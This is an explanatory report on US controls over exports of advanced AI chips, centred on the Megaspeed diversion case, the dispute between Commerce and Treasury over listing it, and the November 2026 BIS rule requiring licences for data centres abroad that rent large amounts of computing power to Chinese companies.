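The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, replied that Nvidia's own representatives had told him chip tracking was feasible. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), he recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia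 did not respond when a journalist asked it to confirm his account. Nvidia's decision to make its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for some customers is firmer evidence that at least basic tracking is feasible, but it doesn't show that the software would withstand an owner determined to defeat it.

Nvidia had also argued in 2025 that a remote off switch in its chips would give hackers a way in. The committee's version does not require one, and it would let companies count some of their existing security practices as a mechanism. This flexibility would make the bill cheaper to comply with, but its effect now depends largely on which mechanism the Commerce Department picks. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* quotes supporters who say the bill would protect US industry as well as national security.

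Any of these mechanisms would detect most diversions only after the chips had gone. In the Super Micro case, servers worth $510 million allegedly went to China within a few weeks, so a monthly check might not have detected the diversion until the whole batch had arrived. But a seller that learned in June 2025 that the servers were missing could have refused Company-1's next order.

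## Rented computing abroad and the November 2026 rule

A Chinese company can use an accelerator over a network connection while the chip stays where its seller expects it to be. Renting computing in a third country long fell largely outside US rules, because they controlled shipments and a customer who rents receives no hardware. The best-known case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly bought more than $4 billion worth of Nvidia chips. US authorities are investigating whether it diverted chips to China, which the company denies. Since 19 November 2026, a data centre abroad has needed a licence to supply Chinese companies with more computing power than about 760 H100s provide.

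### Why renting was not an export

Suppose that in 2025 a Malaysian company bought 5,000 H100s, installed them near Kuala Lumpur and rented them all to ByteDance, the Chinese company that developed TikTok. Malaysia was in none of the restricted country groups, the buyer was not Chinese, and the chips stayed in Malaysia. ByteDance sent programs and data to the chips and got results back. On the usual reading of the rules, nobody needed a licence. If a ByteDance subsidiary had bought the same chips to install there, the seller would have needed one.

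The Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed this requirement for foreign subsidiaries in guidance issued in May 2026. It added that genuine data-centre operators did not have to stop using or servicing chips they already had, but it did not mention renting.

There appears to be no reliable public estimate of how much of Chinese companies' computing power is rented abroad, but there are signs that the share is large. In ChinaTalk's January 2025 discussion *EMERGENCY EDITION*, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis described ByteDance as a top customer of the US cloud companies Oracle and Google. He said Malaysia was adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and attributed a lot of it to ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

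As a rough estimate, a tenth of those three gigawatts could power about 2,000 of Nvidia's NVL72 racks at 145 kW each, ignoring cooling. Those racks would have the computing speed of about 375,000 H100s, more than half of what Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. The one-tenth share is only an assumption, but the estimate shows that renting could easily matter as much as smuggling.

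BIS had already tried to limit rented computing in May 2025, when it rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and its worldwide licence requirement. Its policy statement on cloud providers, summarized in Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), treated selling chips to a provider that trains models for Chinese companies as a red flag for possible use in military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. BIS told sellers to investigate such sales, but a Chinese company could still rent chips to train an ordinary commercial model.

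BIS was stricter about chips inside China. The January 2026 rule on the H200 required safeguards on remote access (Baker McKenzie, 2026), so for ten months a licensed data centre in Shanghai had to meet conditions that did not apply to one in Malaysia.

### Megaspeed's owners and chips

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, the overseas arm of a Chinese video game developer, according to Head Topics' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026). In March 2023 it took its present name, and all its shares passed to Huang Le Limited, a British Virgin Islands company. Huang Le is the Chinese name of Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman. By November 2023 she was no longer listed as a director, and her shares had gone to an entity owned by Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean businessman who is now Megaspeed's chairman and chief executive.

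The records may not show who ran Megaspeed. Singapore's government identified Alice Huang as the company's chief executive, chairperson and one of the key controllers at the time of its 2025 investigation. Megaspeed says she left on 30 August 2025, but Culper Research, which bets on falling share prices, quoted an employee in May 2026 as saying she was "actually still our boss".

Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* reports that Megaspeed's assets rose about 90-fold from late 2023 to 2024, to almost $3 billion. Its revenue rose from nothing in 2023 to more than $294 million in 2024. Part of the money came from the Chinese company Alibaba, whose Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, made a loan in 2024 through Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. Speedmatrix pledged its entire business as collateral. *US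 blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) cites the Financial Times for the loan and for the claim that Megaspeed used its relationship with Alibaba to become an official Nvidia cloud partner.

Megaspeed is accused of moving restricted chips into China, which would violate US export law, and of giving Chinese companies access to chips in Southeast Asia, which US rules mostly did not clearly forbid. Epoch AI included the case in its smuggling estimate because of the first accusation. The two activities are hard to tell apart from sales records, because in both cases a Singapore or Malaysian company buys the hardware and a Chinese company benefits.

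Megaspeed said in December 2025 that inspections and reviews by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illicit transfers. None of the three has publicly confirmed this, according to International Business Times UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer*. In November 2026 the company hired a US law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips. A complete count could address the smuggling accusation, but it would not show who had used the chips over a network.

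Singapore opened its own investigation in February 2025, partly into possible false declarations about server purchases. The authorities questioned Alice Huang and withheld her passport. They suspected her of playing down her role at the company but concluded that they had too little evidence of a crime. The investigation into Megaspeed itself continues. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 10 November 2026 that his ministry was not investigating Speedmatrix and had received no evidence that Speedmatrix had broken Malaysian law.

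### The dispute between Commerce and Treasury

US officials started investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put the company on an internal "no sell" list the next month. The Commerce Department took another 17 months to put it on the Entity List.

On 13 November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained about the delay on television. According to Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026), he said that Treasury, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had for months wanted Megaspeed listed, and that Commerce "has the pen". The news site Axios had reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick resisted because a listing could worsen trade tensions with China, and that Bessent had confronted him about it on 5 November. A Commerce spokesperson called that report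 false and said no such conversation took place.

The trade explanation is plausible because Commerce also left other companies off the list. Before it added Megaspeed, it had added no one since October 2025. The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal* cites an earlier Reuters report that the government had held off listing more than 100 companies that officials considered security risks, including DeepSeek and the memory maker CXMT, to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing.

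The case drew wide attention because of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The New York Times reported that he had been in a relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him, and that US intelligence officials suspected her of working for China. On 8 November, Jensen Huang told employees that he had been unfaithful to his wife, but named no one. He resigned on 12 November. China calls the spying accusation groundless. Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department had not concluded whether Alice Huang was a spy, and the Associated Press could not reach her for comment. Nvidia said it had "no reason to believe" that national security or its own secrets had been compromised. Its board reinstated Jensen Huang on 23 November.

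The Commerce and Justice departments issued a joint statement a few days after Bessent's complaint. It gave the dates of the investigation, said Justice had taken over the criminal case, and promised to prosecute any crime by Megaspeed. It also cited 17 defendants charged in six other smuggling investigations. RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), a commentary on a conservative news site, objects that the statement did not explain why Megaspeed was still not on the Entity List.

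Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said Megaspeed kept buying chips after Nvidia put it on the "no sell" list. He also asked whether Nvidia's ban covered Speedmatrix and another subsidiary, PT Megaspeed International. Neither department has answered. If the ban named only the parent company, Megaspeed could have avoided it by ordering through a subsidiary.

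On 23 November the Commerce Department listed both subsidiaries along with Megaspeed and four other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, including Alibaba's Apex. It cited a "significant risk" of diversion. The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* reports that officials will review licence applications with a presumption of denial. Alibaba called Apex's listing "erroneous", said Apex had never diverted restricted chips, and plans to challenge the decision.

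McGuire argued that the listing omits the usual footnote on foreign-made goods and so might not cover chips made in Taiwan. According to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*, a BIS spokesperson rejected this and said that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed was now unlawful, wherever the chip was made. Even if the spokesperson is right, the listing mainly affects new deliveries. Megaspeed keeps the chips it has, and other rules determine whether Chinese companies may rent them.

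### What the November rule requires

BIS released its rule on remote access a week before it listed Megaspeed. The announcement described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual for a BIS rule. WilmerHale reads this as a sign of the split within the government.

The new section 744.24 of the export regulations requires a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre abroad if the sender knows that the data centre provides or will provide more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. Aggregate TPP is the total processing performance of all the controlled chips these companies can use. A foreign subsidiary counts if its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. BIS reviews applications case by case, but Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’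 2.0* (2026) notes that the rule does not list the factors officials will consider.

The requirement also applies after delivery, because BIS treats a later switch to Chinese customers as a new transfer of the chips. Whoever owns or runs the chips then needs permission, even if they had no part in the original import. Sellers must tell buyers about this requirement when they ship chips without a licence.

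US cloud companies get no exemption for data centres they run abroad. But the rule covers exports and transfers in foreign countries, so it doesn't seem to apply when a Chinese company rents chips that have never left the United States. If so, ByteDance could rent more than 760 H100s from Oracle in Virginia without the licence Oracle would need in Malaysia.

Data centres that already supply "significant" computing power to Chinese companies must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue doing so. The rule does not define "significant". A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) calls it reasonable to expect the 12 million threshold to apply here too. It is also unclear what happens if an operator applies in time and BIS has not decided by the deadline.

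The rule excludes commercial recommender systems if the company reports the arrangement to BIS. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. A system that generates text, images, audio, video or software does not qualify. ByteDance could use rented chips to choose which videos to show its users, but not to write captions for those videos. A provider often cannot see which programs its customers run, so it may have to rely on what they tell it.

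An older rule may require sellers to get a licence even for smaller data centres. Since November 2023, they have needed one to export advanced chips "for" a company with headquarters in China. According to BIS, this covers chips for a data centre where a Chinese company remotely uses more than half of the computing power. Many had understood the rule to apply only to companies that receive the chips, but Holland & Knight quotes BIS as stating that it "is not, and has never been" limited to recipients. If Tencent remotely used 60 of a data centre's 100 H100s, the seller would have needed a licence, although 60 H100s come to less than 1 million TPP.

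On this reading, the 5,000 H100s for ByteDance in the earlier example needed a licence all along if the seller knew about the arrangement. BIS advises companies to report themselves if they violated the requirement. Those companies could reply that BIS's published advice had treated computing services as outside its regulations.

### The five countries and the United Arab Emirates

The rule also added licence requirements for five countries with a high risk of diversion. The table shows how the requirements for processors and servers now differ by destination.

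| Destination | Licence needed because of the destination | How officials review applications |
|---|---|---|
| China, Macau and other D:5 countries | Yes | Case by case for chips up to about the H200 going to China or Macau, otherwise presumption of denial |
| Most countries in groups D:1 and D:4 | Yes | Presumption of approval |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Yes, unless the recipient has US headquarters and the exporter files reports | Case by case |
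| United Arab Emirates | Yes, unless BIS has approved all recipients in advance | Presumption of approval |
| Most other countries, such as Norway | No | Not applicable |

For the five countries, officials also consider how effective each country's own export controls are and how well it cooperates with BIS. A Malaysian data centre therefore faces a stricter review than one in Saudi Arabia, which is in group D:4. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

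If the recipient is a US company, the exporter must report each month who took part in the transaction, where the chips went, and their type, number and TPP. The National Law Review's list of what the report must contain does not include how much computing power the recipient rents to others. As a US company, Microsoft could receive chips in Malaysia without a licence for the destination, but it would still have to check whether its Chinese customers exceeded the 12 million threshold.

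The United Arab Emirates (UAE) gets the most favourable treatment of any country with its own licence requirement. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) eased its controls on the country in July, and the November rule keeps that policy. Companies on an approved list need no licence if everyone who will use the chips is also on the list. Other recipients need a licence, with a presumption of approval. The data-centre rule still applies, so an approved UAE operator needs permission to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

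### What 12 million TPP can do

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which together have a TPP of about 32 million. Renting such a cluster abroad would now require a licence. But the rule limits how much computing speed a Chinese company can rent at once, not for how long. V3 took 2.79 million GPU-hours, and about 760 H800s could supply these in just over five months:

2,790,000 GPU-hours ÷ 760 accelerators ≈ 3,670 hours ≈ 153 days.

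This calculation assumes that the smaller cluster would run as efficiently as DeepSeek's and without interruption. The smaller cluster would have enough memory, since V3 needs about 10.7 TB at 16 bytes per parameter and 760 H800s have about 61 TB. A company trying to keep up with competitors may not want to wait five months for a model, but the threshold does not rule out training one of V3's size.

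Memory and interconnect do not count towards the 12 million. The table shows how much memory a Chinese company could rent at the threshold with different accelerators.

| Accelerator | TPP each | Number at the threshold | Combined memory | Combined memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | About 760 | 61 TB | 2,500 TB/s |
| H200 | 15,832 | About 760 | 107 TB | 3,600 TB/s |
| GB200 | About 40,000 | 300 | 58 TB | 2,400 TB/s |

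The H200 is the best of the three for generating text. The 300 GB200s would fill just over four NVL72 racks, and their fast scale-up network would suit them better to training models that need a lot of communication between chips. The rule treats all three clusters as equal. It also treats 760 H100s on one network the same as 760 in separate servers, though only the first group could efficiently train a large model.

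Aggregate TPP includes only controlled chips, so it leaves out accelerators such as the H20, which is just below the thresholds in 3A090. Under this definition, a Chinese company could rent any number of H20s in a third country, including the roughly 13,700 needed to match the peak speed of DeepSeek's cluster. BIS could stop this with a letter to the supplier, like the one it sent Nvidia in 2025.

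The data-centre rule also excludes HBM sold separately. A Taiwanese company could still buy Korean HBM, put it on processors too slow to be covered by 3A090 and sell them to a Malaysian data centre with Chinese customers. Neither the memory nor the processors would count towards the threshold. The control on HBM shipments to China still applies, but it doesn't cover use of the memory over a network.

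WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low" and compares it with the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have allowed more than twice as much without a licence. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) gives the earlier rule's limit as 26.9 million TPP, or about 1,700 H100s. The two limits are not directly comparable, because the earlier one applied to the chips a recipient could import in a year, whoever used them, while the new rule counts only what Chinese and other D:5 companies rent.

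### Splitting the computing among providers

As WilmerHale describes the rule, BIS adds up the computing power that all companies from D:5 countries and Macau receive at a data centre, not each customer's total across data centres. Twenty small Chinese firms that each rented 40 H100s from the same data centre would together exceed the threshold. One large company could stay below it while renting 7,000 H100s, with a combined TPP of about 111 million, if it rented 700 from each of ten unrelated data centres.

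To prevent this, the rule counts "linked data centers" together. These are separate sites whose networks let them share work as a single pool of computing power. A digital connection is enough, even without a direct cable, so an operator cannot split one cluster between two buildings and count each half separately.

A customer who combines unrelated providers is a harder case. If the company in the example trained one model across its ten data centres with a method such as DiLoCo, the sites would share a workload and might count as linked. But each provider would see only a customer exchanging data over the internet. Generating text for users would not require the sites to exchange data, since each could run its own copy of the model. Unless the ten providers compared customer lists, none would have an obvious way to notice that the customer was also using the others.

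Chinese companies can also conceal their use of rented computing by going through another company. The rule covers this indirect access, including when a customer outside China trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to it. A data centre operator in Japan might know that its customer is a software firm in Singapore, but not whom the firm works for. The operator would have to ask about its customers' customers, who have little reason to answer.

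### What a seller has to know

Sellers need a licence only if they have "knowledge", which export law defines broadly. Sellers must obtain information about how a data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in China or another D:5 country owns or controls them, and keep records of the answers.

Law firms disagree about what follows if the data centre won't answer. WilmerHale and Holland & Knight write that the rule then presumes the seller has knowledge, while A&O Shearman and the National Law Review describe the silence as a red flag. A seller might resolve a red flag with other information, such as company records or a site visit, but that may not be enough if the rule presumes knowledge.

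The question about control covers more than the licence requirement, which depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. Megaspeed shows why this matters. By late 2023 its public records named a Singaporean owner, so a seller who checked only headquarters and shareholders would have found no link to China. A loan from an Alibaba subsidiary secured on an entire business is a much clearer warning, but the seller would have to look for it.

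BIS and the seller depend on the data centre operator for most of this information, but the operator earns money from the customers it is supposed to report. An operator that loses its Chinese customers may be left with expensive accelerators and no one to rent them to. The threat of losing future chip supplies gives it a reason to report honestly, but only if it thinks someone might discover a false report.

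### Legal authority and reactions

It is uncertain whether BIS can regulate rented computing under existing law. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to let the government restrict foreign adversaries' access to AI chips through cloud services. This suggests BIS thought it needed new powers. The bill had some support from both parties but had not become law by 18 November. Later that month, Gulf News reported that export-control bills were heading for the annual defence bill, but did not name them.

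BIS calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). BIS's legal argument is that the rule regulates the hardware, whose use changes when the operator rents it to a Chinese company. That argument is stronger for a data centre that switches most of its chips to Chinese customers than for one that rents them some chips for a few weeks. A successful challenge to the data-centre rule would not necessarily affect the licences for Malaysia and the other four countries, because those licences control ordinary shipments.

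Law firms have mostly advised companies to check their customers now and to ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for clarification before the comment period ends on 19 January 2027. Nvidia has formed a committee on export controls. BIS (2026) has already published instructions for companies that want to use the exclusion for recommender systems, but warns that the instructions may change.

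Host countries have been cautious. Singapore's police say the country does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls but does not condone businesses that use it to get around them. RedState reports that, according to two people familiar with the case, Singapore received only limited US cooperation when it asked for help tracing Megaspeed's servers.

The Commerce Department warned that it could respond with import restrictions or additions to the Entity List if countries tolerate evasion. Malaysia's trade minister announced in November that data centres there would have to disclose how many accelerators they import and how much power they use. Those figures could help reveal accelerators that have left the country, because missing ones would use no electricity there, but they won't identify the customers using those that remain.
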